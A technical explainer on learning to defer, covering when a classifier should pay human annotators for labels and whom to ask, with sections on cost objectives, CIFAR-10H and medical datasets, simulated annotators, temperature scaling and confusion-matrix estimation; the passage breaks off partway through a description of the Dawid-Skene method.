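# Deciding when a classifier should ask human annotators, and which ones, when every answer costs money

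## The decision and the quantities it depends on

Classification means assigning an input to one class from a fixed list, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "dog", or an X-ray "fracture" or "no fracture". A classifier is a program that learns to do this from examples whose classes are already known. For each input $x$, most modern classifiers produce a probability vector $m(x)$, which has one number per class and sums to 1. The entry for class $j$ is $m_j(x)$. Without human input, the system answers with the class that has the largest entry.

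Some of a classifier's answers are wrong, and a person looking at the same input might have done better. Hospitals have radiologists, banks have fraud analysts, and anyone can hire workers on a crowdsourcing site to label pictures. We call these people annotators, though papers also call them experts, labellers or humans. They make mistakes too, and different annotators make different kinds. Their time also costs money. A senior radiologist may cost several times as much as a trainee and still be no better on some kinds of scan. So for each input we have to decide whether to pay for human answers and, if so, whose.

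*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways of reaching the final label. The classifier can label the input alone. In deferral, the system hands the input to an annotator, whose answer becomes final regardless of the classifier's probabilities. In combination, the system buys an answer and merges it with those probabilities. Most deferral methods have no way to merge answers, and most merging methods leave out what the answers cost.

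Some systems keep all three options open on every input. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that has $2M + 1$ choices with $M$ annotators: use the classifier alone, defer to any one annotator, or combine the classifier's prediction with any one annotator's answer. Three annotators give seven choices. The count grows much faster if the system may also consult groups. Ten annotators, for example, form 1,023 different groups.

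Deferring to an annotator costs the same as combining the classifier's prediction with that annotator's answer, since both require one label. If all the estimates behind it are right, combination makes no more errors on average than deferral, because the system can always use the annotator's answer when the classifier has nothing to add. But combination needs trustworthy probabilities from the classifier and a fairly detailed picture of the annotator's mistakes. If either is badly off, the merged label can be worse than the annotator's own. Deferral only requires judging whether the classifier or the annotator is more likely to be right.

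Even that judgement depends on the annotator as well as the classifier. Asking for help whenever the largest entry in the vector is small can go wrong, because the annotator may do even worse on those cases. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, it is better to use the model's unreliable answer.

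### The terms

A probability vector helps with this decision only if its probabilities match how often the classes are correct. A classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs where it gives some class a probability of 0.60, that class is correct about 60% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Many classifiers are not calibrated. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, note that modern neural networks tend towards overconfidence, so a class given a probability of 0.95 might be correct only 85% of the time. A system that weighs the chance of an error against the price of a label makes wasteful choices when it gets that chance wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that even in the simplest case, where a classifier may only answer or abstain, the standard rule stops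 giving the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. Calibration does not guarantee accuracy, though. A classifier that always gives each of three equally common classes a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help identify the class of any particular picture.

Annotators usually give a label without probabilities, so their reliability has to be estimated from their past answers. The standard summary is a confusion matrix $\phi$ for each annotator, where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $i$ when the true class is $j$. Each column corresponds to a true class and adds up to 1, but the rows need not. Suppose an annotator calls every doubtful animal a cat. This annotator answers "cat" on 30% of dog photographs, so $\phi_{\text{cat},\text{dog}} = 0.30$, but rarely answers "dog" on cat photographs, say $\phi_{\text{dog},\text{cat}}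 = 0.03$. A "dog" answer is therefore much stronger evidence than a "cat" answer, which an overall accuracy of about 85% would hide. Some software puts true classes in the rows, and reading such a table as if they were in the columns would make "cat" look like the stronger evidence.

Methods that merge several answers nearly always assume conditional independence, which means that, given the true class, one labeller's answer carries no information about another's. The assumption fails when, for example, a blurred photo of a dog looks like a cat to everybody, including the classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues rely on this assumption but say it is unlikely to hold exactly.

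An error is a final label that differs from the right one, so identifying errors requires deciding which label is right. Ground truth is a label fixed independently of the annotators, such as a biopsy result, so all the annotators can agree and still be wrong. Often no such label exists. Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that in medical imaging there may be no final pathology report, only the opinions of several doctors.

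The other possible target is consensus, the most common answer of the whole pool. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (Showalter, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) uses this target. Its example is a hospital that regards the joint verdict of its radiologists as the ideal answer but wants to consult only as many of them as each case requires. An annotator's answer, which would only be evidence about the label if the target were ground truth, is part of the label itself when the target is consensus. In a pool of five, three matching votes settle the label, and the other two cannot change it. Asking all five brings the error to zero by definition, ties aside, but the five may still be wrong about the scan. Error rates against consensus and against ground truth are therefore not comparable, even on the same images.

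The label cost, $c_a$, is the price of one answer from annotator $a$. The error cost, $C$, is the loss from one wrong final label. Both must be in the same unit, which is often the hardest part of the set-up. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) mentions the difficulty of setting a cost for abstention when errors come in different physical units. Minutes of a doctor's time, for example, are hard to compare with missed tumours. A budget, $B$, caps what the system may spend on labels and lets a manager avoid openly naming an error cost.

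### The objective

For a single input $x$, let $S$ be the group of annotators the system asks. The group may be empty. The expected cost of asking exactly that group is

$$C \cdot P(\text{final label wrong} \mid x, S) \; + \; \sum_{a \in S} c_a .$$

The system should pick the $S$ that makes this smallest. It chooses before anyone has answered, so the error probability is an average over all the answers the group might give.

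Averaged over many inputs, the same formula becomes the error rate times $C$, plus the average spending per input. Suppose an error costs 10, a label costs 1, and the classifier alone errs on 12% of inputs. Using it alone then costs 1.2 per input. Suppose asking one annotator about the most doubtful 40% of inputs halves the error rate to 6%. The cost falls to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. Asking about every input might lower the error rate to 4%, but the cost would rise to 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so the most accurate of the three policies would also have the highest total cost. Only the ratio of the error cost to the label prices affects the choice of policy, so doubling the error cost has the same effect on that choice as halving the price of every label.

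Using a single cost for all errors is a simplification. Alves and colleagues (2024) object in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that earlier work on deferral neglects differences between errors, even though in medicine a false alarm generally does less harm than a missed disease. Replacing the error probability with an expected loss accounts for these differences by weighting each possible mistake by its own cost. This can change the final label as well as the decision to ask. If a patient has a 5% chance of a disease, a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, then answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 5 and answering "disease" has one of 0.95, so "disease" is the better answer even though it is less probable.

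In the budgeted form, the system minimises the error probability subject to a limit on label costs. Mallela, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *PLACO*, cap the total price of the annotators asked about each input. Showalter and colleagues seek the lowest error rate for a given average spend over a stream of inputs, which is more flexible. If each label costs 1 and the budget is 1 per photograph, a cap per input allows at most one label for each photograph, while an average budget allows the system to buy none for nine easy photographs and ten for a hard one. Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead require the classifier to decide at least a chosen share of inputs alone, called the classifier-only share. Without such a limit, a system trained only for accuracy would almost always ask an annotator, because annotators are usually more accurate than the classifier.

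A policy that is optimal for the priced form is also optimal for the budgeted form when the budget equals its average spending. Suppose a policy minimises the priced objective and spends an average of 0.4 per input. If another policy made fewer errors while spending 0.4 or less, its total cost would be lower, which contradicts the first policy being optimal. So every error cost has a corresponding average budget, and a manager who sets a budget has in effect put a price on errors. For classifiers that can only answer or abstain, Franc and colleagues proved the stronger result that pricing abstentions, capping the error rate on answered inputs and capping the number of abstentions all lead to the same kind of rule, with different thresholds. The classifier answers when the expected loss is below the threshold, abstains when it is above, and if necessary randomises when the two are equal. The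 argument about average budgets does not extend to a cap on each input, because money left over from one input cannot then be spent on another that needs it.

### A running example

Take a photograph of an animal and three classes: cat, dog and deer. They are three of the ten classes in CIFAR-10H, the set of human-labelled photographs behind many of the experiments on this problem. The classifier, which has good calibration, outputs 0.60 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for deer. One annotator is available. This person is right 80% of the time on every class and spreads the mistakes evenly, with this confusion matrix:

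| Annotator's answer | True class: cat | True class: dog | True class: deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| deer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An error costs 10 and a label costs 1. The system can answer "cat" without buying a label, or it can pay for one and either accept the annotator's answer or combine it with the classifier's three probabilities. The annotator is not biased towards any class, so only the classifier's probabilities can justify treating the answers "dog" and "deer" differently. The example also assumes that the annotator's errors are conditionally independent of the classifier's, and that there is a ground truth, the animal in front of the camera.

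### Where the method comes from

The oldest idea here is the reject option, which lets a classifier withhold an answer for a fixed penalty. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule, which is to withhold whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds that penalty. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when the patient's true response is not available. Madras and colleagues replaced Chow's fixed penalty with the errors of the person who takes over, and called the result learning to defer. In 2021 Kerrigan and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine one annotator's label with the classifier's calibrated probabilities, and on two image datasets the combined labels were more accurate than either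 source alone. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards unbiased and accurate deferral to multiple experts*, and Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, allocated inputs among a team of people. Singh, Jain and Jha (2023), in *On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy*, extended the Bayesian formula to many annotators and added a procedure for choosing whose answers to count. That procedure needs everybody's answer before it can choose, so it improves accuracy without saving money. PLACO instead chooses the group from predicted labels, so only its members need to be paid.

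### The order of the work

Nobody can tell what a label is worth without a formula for using it, and the formula needs estimates of who errs and how. The work therefore runs in roughly this order:

1. Gather inputs with human labels and, where one exists, a ground truth.
2. Calibrate the classifier and estimate a confusion matrix for each annotator.
3. Set up the formula that merges human labels with the classifier's probabilities.
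4. Decide, for each new input, whether any label is worth its price.
5. If one is, choose whom to ask, either as a group or one person at a time.
6. Keep each annotator's workload within limits, and update the estimates when people's accuracy changes.
7. Measure the whole team's errors against what it spends.

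## The datasets and how their annotators are constructed

Most studies of this problem reuse existing human labels, usually from CIFAR-10H. This dataset has many labels but very few from any one person, so researchers who want a team of five or ten annotators have to build one. How they build it determines how skilled the annotators are and how often they make the same mistakes as each other.

### CIFAR-10H

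CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its test set has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 per class. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected labels for the whole test set through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, so that they could train classifiers on the full spread of human answers. The low resolution suited them because people rarely mislabel sharp photographs of distinct objects, so a modest number of answers would show little disagreement.

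Each of 2,571 workers labelled 200 photographs, 20 from each class, by clicking one of ten labels around the picture. Every 20 trials, a picture with an obvious label served as an attention check. The researchers dropped the 14 workers who scored below 75% on these checks. The other 2,557 supplied 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph, with a range of 47 to 63. A session took 15 minutes on average and paid $1.50, so each label cost about three quarters of a cent, and all the labels for one photograph cost less than 40 cents on average. A radiologist's time is far more expensive. Studies that use these labels make up their own prices. Showalter and colleagues charge 1 for every answer, while Mallela and colleagues give each annotator a random price.

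The workers' mean accuracy was 94.9%, or about ten mistakes in 200 photographs, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026). *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) gives the same mean with a spread of 5.28 percentage points, presumably the standard deviation across workers. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which presents a method for inferring the right label from several annotators' answers, calls the agreement in the full dataset "unrealistically high" for a benchmark of this kind. Ordinary labelling projects have more errors and far fewer labels per item, so the paper's main tests use only 511 of the workers, enough to leave every photograph with at least one label.

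### ImageNet-16H and the medical datasets

ImageNet-16H, which Steyvers and colleagues released in 2022, is smaller and harder. It has 16 classes, such as chair and bear, and four levels of phase noise, a distortion that breaks up the shapes in a picture. There are 1,200 images at each level, and each of the 4,800 images has six human labels. Showalter and colleagues describe the lowest level as the original photographs without noise. Kelly, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, instead call it low noise, with a setting of 80, compared with 125 for the noisiest images. The noise lets researchers make the task harder for both the classifier and the annotators. But with six labels per image, a study that uses only real answers can have at most six annotators.

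Kelly and colleagues also use two medical datasets in which the same identified readers labelled every image. In ChestX-Ray, five board-certified radiologists marked 810 chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. Their accuracies run from 83.7% to 93.2%. In Chaoyang, three pathologists sorted 2,139 images of the colon into normal, serrated, adenocarcinoma and adenoma. Their accuracies differ a great deal from class to class, as do those of the classifier that Kelly and colleagues pair with them:

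| Chaoyang | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 67.5% | 78.8% | 99.2% | 96.3% | 85.9% |
| Pathologist 2 | 92.3% | 62.9% | 98.4% | 59.9% | 81.7% |
| Pathologist 3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Classifier | 91.2% | 55.3% | 96.8% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

The second pathologist is much better than the first on class 1 and much worse on class 4, so which of them is better to ask depends on the image. Kelly and colleagues define accuracy in their experiments as agreement with the readers' consensus, so the third pathologist's 99.2% means only that the other two almost never outvoted this pathologist.

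Because every reader saw every image, these datasets preserve any mistakes the readers shared. They are also small. The radiologists gave 4,050 labels in total, less than 1% of the number in CIFAR-10H.

### No worker covers the test set

Each CIFAR-10H worker labelled 200 of the 10,000 photographs, or 2%, so two workers have about four in common on average. For three workers the expected number is $10{,}000 \times 0.02^3 = 0.08$, so most trios have none. A study of five annotators on CIFAR-10H can't simply pick five real workers and merge their answers, because the five would almost certainly have no photograph in common. Four shared photographs are also far too few to measure whether two workers tend to make the same mistakes.

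Kelly and colleagues give a different reason for constructing annotators. They say CIFAR-10H does not identify individual workers, but the raw data do, though only by number. Mou and colleagues describe records that list each worker's answers in the order the images were shown, with response times, and they follow workers 54, 454 and 1004 through their sessions. The benchmark in *CROWDLAB* also depends on knowing which worker gave each label.

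The disagreement probably arises because the data circulate in more than one form. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), for example, uses a table that counts the answers in each class for each photograph but doesn't show who gave them. Kelly and colleagues worked from columns of labels, and a column doesn't necessarily correspond to one person. But they were right that they had to construct annotators, because even a worker with a known ID labeled only 200 photographs and can't answer for the other 9,800.

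Anyone who uses the raw records has to decide whether to exclude workers based on the attention checks. Worker 454 passed only six of ten, below the cut-off that Peterson and colleagues used, but the records still contain this worker's answers.

### Drawing answers from the crowd

The simplest way to simulate an annotator is to pick one of a photograph's labels at random and treat it as the annotator's answer. Kerrigan and colleagues did this to test their formula for merging one label with a classifier's probabilities. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* does the same by sampling from the label counts.

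An annotator made this way errs more often on the photographs that the crowd mislabelled more often. For example, suppose a blurred photograph of a dog and a clear one have 50 labels each. 40 workers called the blurred one a dog, 8 a cat and 2 a deer, while 49 called the clear one a dog and 1 a deer. A randomly chosen label is right with probability 0.80 on the blurred photograph and 0.98 on the clear one.

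If the recipe supplies several annotators, this shared difficulty breaks conditional independence. Suppose 5% of all labels are wrong. If every photograph were equally hard, two random labels would both be wrong on $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$ of photographs. If instead all the errors fell on a tenth of the photographs, and half the labels on each of those were wrong, the overall error rate would still be 5%, but both labels would be wrong on $0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5\%$ of photographs, ten times as often. Real crowds presumably fall between these extremes. A formula that assumes independence will then overestimate the probability that two annotators who agree are right, and this error shows up on data built with this recipe.

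Showalter and colleagues needed annotators who had each labeled every photograph, so they combined labels from many workers into 50 composite annotators. They drew pools of 3, 10 or 50 from these. The labels on each photograph came from real workers, so the composite annotators disagree about as much as the workers did.

The composites hardly differ in skill, though. At 200 labels per worker, a composite needs labels from at least 50 people. If it joined the complete sessions of 50 randomly chosen workers, a spread of 5.28 points between individuals would shrink to about $5.28/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.75$ points between composites. This similarity isn't a problem in this study, because the method treats all annotators as interchangeable and decides only how many to ask, but it would make the pool a poor test of a method for choosing whom to ask.

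### Setting the annotators' skills by hand

Mallela and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing each annotator's accuracy in advance. An annotator with accuracy $a$ gives the true class $y$ with probability $a$ on every photograph. Otherwise the answer comes from the crowd's mistakes on that photograph. If $g_x(k)$ is the share of the crowd that answered $k$ for photograph $x$, the probability of the wrong answer $k$ is

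$$(1-a)\,\frac{g_x(k)}{\sum_{i \neq y} g_x(i)} .$$

If the whole crowd was right, all the wrong classes are equally likely.

With $a = 0.8$, the answers to the blurred dog are the same as under random sampling: "dog" with probability 0.80, "cat" with 0.16 and "deer" with 0.04. But the annotator is also wrong 20% of the time on the clear dog, and the wrong answer is always "deer", the only wrong label any worker chose (one in 50 did). Clear photographs are as hard for these annotators as blurred ones. Two annotators with accuracy 0.8 both err on 4% of photographs, clear or blurred, as conditional independence requires. Their wrong answers can still match, as on the clear dog, so the assumption doesn't hold completely. But the recipe removes the main way in which real annotators violate it, which favours the formula that Mallela and colleagues use to merge the answers.

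Simulating annotators also creates wide gaps in skill. Mallela and colleagues use pools of 5, 7, 10 and 15 annotators, with accuracies from 0.3 to 0.9. Even the best of these is less accurate than the average CIFAR-10H worker. Accuracies spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of about 17 points, roughly three times that of the real workers. Mou and colleagues found a few workers who were close to chance for most of their sessions, but attribute this to disengaged or random clicking. A method that can tell a 0.9 annotator from a 0.3 annotator gains far more in the simulated pool than it could by choosing among typical members of the real crowd.

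Kelly and colleagues gave each annotator a weak class instead. They merged the ten classes, in order, into three (1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 10). In Peterson and colleagues' class order, cat, deer and dog all fall into the second group, so mistaking a dog for a cat is no longer an error. Kelly and colleagues then built three annotators from separate blocks of about 15 label columns. An annotator answers with the most common of ten labels in its two strong classes. In its weak class it gives a "minority opinion", a label chosen at random from those in the block that differ from the consensus, if any do.

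The resulting annotators are right on more than 99% of images in their strong classes and 69.5% to 78.9% in their weak one. Their overall accuracy ranges from about 90% to 94%. (The appendix gives 99.6% for the third annotator, but the per-class figures imply about 90.7%.) Each strong answer combines the judgements of ten people but counts as one query. Since each annotator is weak in a different class, two of the three are nearly always right on any image, so a method that learns each annotator's weak class can do very well with few queries. Real annotators can also have weak classes, as the Chaoyang pathologists do, but theirs overlap. The first two pathologists are both well below the third on class 2.

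For ImageNet-16H, Kelly and colleagues used largely the same method, with the classes merged into objects, animals and transport. They took two annotators' labels from images at noise levels 95 and 110, and the third annotator's from images at 110 and 125. Some of the difference between the annotators therefore comes from how noisy the workers' images were.

The three annotators in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) are specialists too. Each draws its answers at random from a third of the crowd's labels, and added noise makes it unreliable on all but four of the ten classes. The three sets of four, with classes numbered from 0, are {6, 7, 8, 9}, {0, 1, 2, 9} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. No set includes class 5, which is dog in the usual order, so the system has no specialist to ask about photographs of dogs.

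### Labels for photographs that nobody labelled

CIFAR-10H covers only the test photographs. A model that learns when to defer, and to whom, usually also needs each annotator's answers to the 50,000 training photographs, and those answers don't exist. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* simulates them for the models in its comparison by sampling from the workers' confusion matrices. Its own method uses only 1,500 labels per annotator, which is still more than seven times as many as any worker provided.

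An answer sampled from a confusion matrix depends only on the true class. If an annotator's matrix has them recognising 93% of dogs, they answer "dog" with probability 0.93 whether the photograph of the dog is blurred or clear. Provided each annotator's answers are sampled separately, the answers of different annotators are exactly independent given the true class. A model trained on such answers can learn that someone is bad at dogs but not that they are bad at blurred photographs, even though help with blurred photographs may be exactly what is worth paying for.

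Splitting the test set avoids sampled answers of this kind. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* trains on half of the test photographs, with answers drawn from their real counts, and tests on the other half. A second model learns from the training half to predict when the annotator errs, and its predictions fill in the missing information for the 50,000 training photographs. This keeps the link between errors and individual photographs, but the second model has only 5,000 labelled examples to learn it from.

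*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes its annotators as real, and they are real people, but nearly all of their answers are filled in. The paper draws 5, 10 or 20 workers at random from those with at least 200 labels, a condition that every worker who finished the task meets. Each worker labelled only 2% of the 10,000 photographs, so twenty workers supply about 4,000 of the 200,000 answers needed. Montreuil and colleagues fill in the rest with a smoothed guess based on class frequencies, which ignores what is particular to the photograph.

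Mou and colleagues also simulate annotators whose chance of answering correctly depends only on how far they are into a session. They then test the trained system on each worker's 200 actual answers, replayed in their original order. Unlike the simulated answers, these reflect which photographs the worker found difficult. With so few answers per person, the test can detect only fairly large effects. For one of the three workers, the improvement over a system that ignores time was too small to distinguish from chance.

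## Calibrating the classifier and estimating each annotator's errors

Calibrating the classifier and estimating the annotators' confusion matrices both require labelled inputs. Calibration needs inputs that the classifier did not train on, because networks tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones. Annotators can be tested on any inputs with known classes that are about as hard as those the system will later ask about. A third set must be held out to evaluate the classifier and annotators together. *Split the Labor* (2026), on merging labels from several sources, warns that estimating error rates and scoring the result on the same examples would contaminate every figure.

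### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling. It raises each of the classifier's probabilities to the same power and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$\tilde m_j(x) = \frac{m_j(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_k m_k(x)^{1/T}} .$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one brings them closer together, and a lower one spreads them apart. Suppose the classifier in the running example had originally given cat 0.742, dog 0.253 and deer 0.005. With $T = 2$, the formula takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. The order of the classes never changes, so the classifier's own accuracy stays the same. Many papers apply the temperature to logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that both versions give identical results, so the method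 also works when only the classifier's probabilities are available.

To fit $T$, take $n$ held-out inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and minimise

$$L(T) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \log \tilde m_{y_\ell}(x_\ell) .$$

An input adds little to this loss when its correct class has a high probability, and a great deal when that probability is close to zero. A few confident mistakes therefore push $T$ up. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found the best temperature in about ten steps, which took a fraction of a second. They also suggest that networks become overconfident because, once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can only reduce its training loss further by becoming more certain.

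Their main measure is the expected calibration error. It groups predictions by their largest probability, takes the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For a 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut this error from 4.6% to 0.83% on CIFAR-10, and from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 images, raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.49%. But a single temperature can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about cats and underconfident about deer.

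Very small samples cause a different problem, because the classifier may make no mistakes on them. Mattei and Loureiro prove that exactly one temperature is best if the classifier makes at least one mistake on the held-out inputs. If it makes none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the classifier becomes completely certain of every prediction. With ten held-out inputs, a classifier that is right 94% of the time has a 54% chance of making no mistakes. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1.

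Kerrigan and colleagues use a prior instead, meaning a starting belief that the data then revise. They give $\log T$ a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and, for CIFAR-10, standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. Before any data arrive, the best guess is therefore $T = e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, and about two thirds of the probability lies between 1 and 2.7. The fit minimises

$$-\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \log \tilde m_{y_\ell}(x_\ell) + \frac{(\log T - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2} .$$

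The second term rules out a temperature of zero, and it matters less as more inputs are added to the sum. These are the calibration errors for four networks on CIFAR-10H. The classwise error applies the same idea to each class's probability separately.

| Network | Expected error, uncalibrated | 10 labelled photographs | 5,000 labelled photographs | Classwise error, uncalibrated | 10 labelled photographs |
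|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.23% | 3.03% | 2.99% | 0.81% | 0.58% |
| ResNet-164 | 2.98% | 1.95% | 1.89% | 0.39% | 0.31% |
| PreResNet-164 | 3.03% | 2.31% | 2.27% | 0.29% | 0.28% |
| DenseNet-BC | 2.18% | 1.76% | 1.73% | 0.23% | 0.24% |

Ten photographs gave nearly all the improvement that 5,000 did. Ten photographs carry little information about $T$, so much of the gain probably comes from the prior, which happens to suit overconfident networks. The classwise error matters more for merging labels because the merging formula uses every entry of the vector. This error hardly changed for the last two networks.

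### Counting an annotator's errors

When the true labels are known, the simplest way to estimate an annotator's confusion matrix is to count how often they give each label to inputs of each class. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of inputs of class $j$ that the annotator labelled $i$, the estimate of $\phi_{ij}$ is $n_{ij}$ divided by the total number of class $j$ inputs they labelled. This works well with hundreds of labels per class, but badly when there are only three.

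The standard repair is to add imaginary answers, called pseudo-counts, to the table before counting the real ones. If $\alpha_{ij}$ is the pseudo-count for answer $i$ on class $j$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\phi_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij} + n_{ij}}{\sum_k (\alpha_{kj} + n_{kj})} .$$

Each column has a Dirichlet prior, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1, and the formula gives the mean of the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (Simpson, Roberts and colleagues, 2012) used such priors for volunteers who searched telescope images for supernovae, because many had labelled too few images for their reliability to be estimated from their answers alone.

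For example, take ten classes, with a pseudo-count of 9 on the right answer and 1/9 on each of the nine wrong ones. That amounts to ten imaginary answers per class, 90% of them right. The annotator then labels three photographs of cats, calling two of them cats and one a dog:

| Answer | Pseudo-count | Real answers | Raw estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 9 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.846 |
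| dog | 1/9 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| each of the other eight | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 0.009 |

The smoothed estimate for "cat" is $11/13 \approx 0.85$, much closer to the prior's 0.90 than to the raw two thirds. After 200 photographs of cats, the ten imaginary answers would barely change the estimate.

The zeros in the raw column are a bigger problem than the rough 0.667. To merge an annotator's answer with the classifier's prediction, the system multiplies each class's probability by the matrix entry for that answer, so a zero entry rules out the class however probable the classifier thought it was. Suppose the classifier gives cat 0.999 and deer 0.001, and this annotator answers "deer". The raw matrix has $\phi_{\text{deer},\text{cat}} = 0$, because the annotator has labeled three cats and called none of them a deer. Cat's product is therefore zero, and the merged label is deer. With the smoothed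 entry, cat's product is $0.0085 \times 0.999 \approx 0.0085$. Deer's is $0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$, if the deer column still holds only the prior, so cat keeps about 90% of the probability. With ten annotators, a zero in one annotator's matrix can rule out a class that the other nine all chose.

Kerrigan and colleagues use the most probable matrix rather than the mean, which means subtracting 1 from every pseudo-count in the formula. Pseudo-counts of 1/9 would then allow zeros in the matrix again, so this version needs pseudo-counts above 1. Kerrigan and colleagues choose values that make the annotator's most probable accuracy on every class equal to the classifier's accuracy on its training set. This needs no human labels, but it is an odd guess at a person's accuracy, and probably a high one, since networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly. The guess does little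 harm with CIFAR-10H workers, who average about 95%, but it would do more with the second Chaoyang pathologist, who agrees with the consensus on only 59.9% of class 4.

Priors in recent work differ widely in strength. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which merges the labels of two language models, uses pseudo-counts of 2 for the right answer and 0.5 for each wrong one. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of labelled video clips, adds 50 pseudo-counts to the right answers of its in-house experts, who had no record from earlier work. It takes many real answers to correct a prior that strong. If an expert got 10 out of 20 wrong, and the prior added 50 right answers and no wrong ones, the estimate of their accuracy would still be $60/70 \approx 0.86$.

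### How many labels a matrix takes

Each CIFAR-10H worker gave 200 labels, or 20 per class. If a worker's true accuracy on a class is 0.90, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 20} \approx 0.07$, so the worker's accuracy could easily appear to be 0.80 or 0.97. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would require 225 labels per class, or 2,250 in all.

The probability of each specific wrong answer is even harder to estimate. If the worker spreads the remaining 10% evenly over nine wrong answers, each has a probability of about 0.011 and an 80% chance of never appearing in 20 labels. About 72 of the 90 wrong-answer entries in the raw matrix would then be zero. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proves that no method can avoid this problem in general. The best achievable squared error for a column shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number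 of labels the annotator gave on that class, so the estimates are worst for rare classes.

The alternative is to estimate fewer numbers. If each annotator has one accuracy and mistakes are spread evenly, all 200 labels contribute to the same estimate, and its standard error falls to 0.02. But the matrix then can't show that someone calls every doubtful animal a cat. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this version needed very few labels but fitted the data less well than a full matrix. *Split the Labor* had too few labels for full matrices, so it uses an intermediate model. For each class, it records only whether a source names that class, names another or abstains, and it pools the rare classes. The number of parameters then grows with the number of classes instead of its square.

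*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) estimates one accuracy for each of dozens of language models that judge which of two answers is better. A judge that is right on $c$ of $n$ labelled comparisons gets the weight $\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$. One right answer out of one gives a weight of 0.69, whereas the raw counts, $\log\frac{c}{n-c}$, would give an infinite weight. Thirty right answers out of 40 give 1.04. The same formula would work for people who choose between two classes.

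Training the classifier and the matrices together also helps when the sample is small. Moriyama, Nakayama and Baba (2026), in *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling*, did this with emoji labels for tweets from four people and a language model. They then estimated each annotator's chance of being right about a tweet as $\sum_j \phi_{jj}\, m_j(x)$, the annotator's accuracy on each class weighted by the classifier's probability for that class. Even with only samples of the training data, assigning tweets by these estimates was more accurate than assigning them at random or by each annotator's overall past accuracy.

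### Estimating errors without ground truth

If several annotators have labelled the same inputs, we can estimate who tends to be wrong from their answers, without ground truth. Dawid and Skene's method alternates between guessing the true classes using each annotator's confusion matrix and re-estimating the matrices from those guesses. Here $h_a(x)$ is annotator $a$'s answer on input $x$, and $q_x(j)$ is the current estimate of the probability that $x$ belongs to class $j$.

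1. Start by setting $q_x(j)$ to the share of annotators who answered $j$.
2. Count each annotator's answers as if these probabilities were fractions of a true label:
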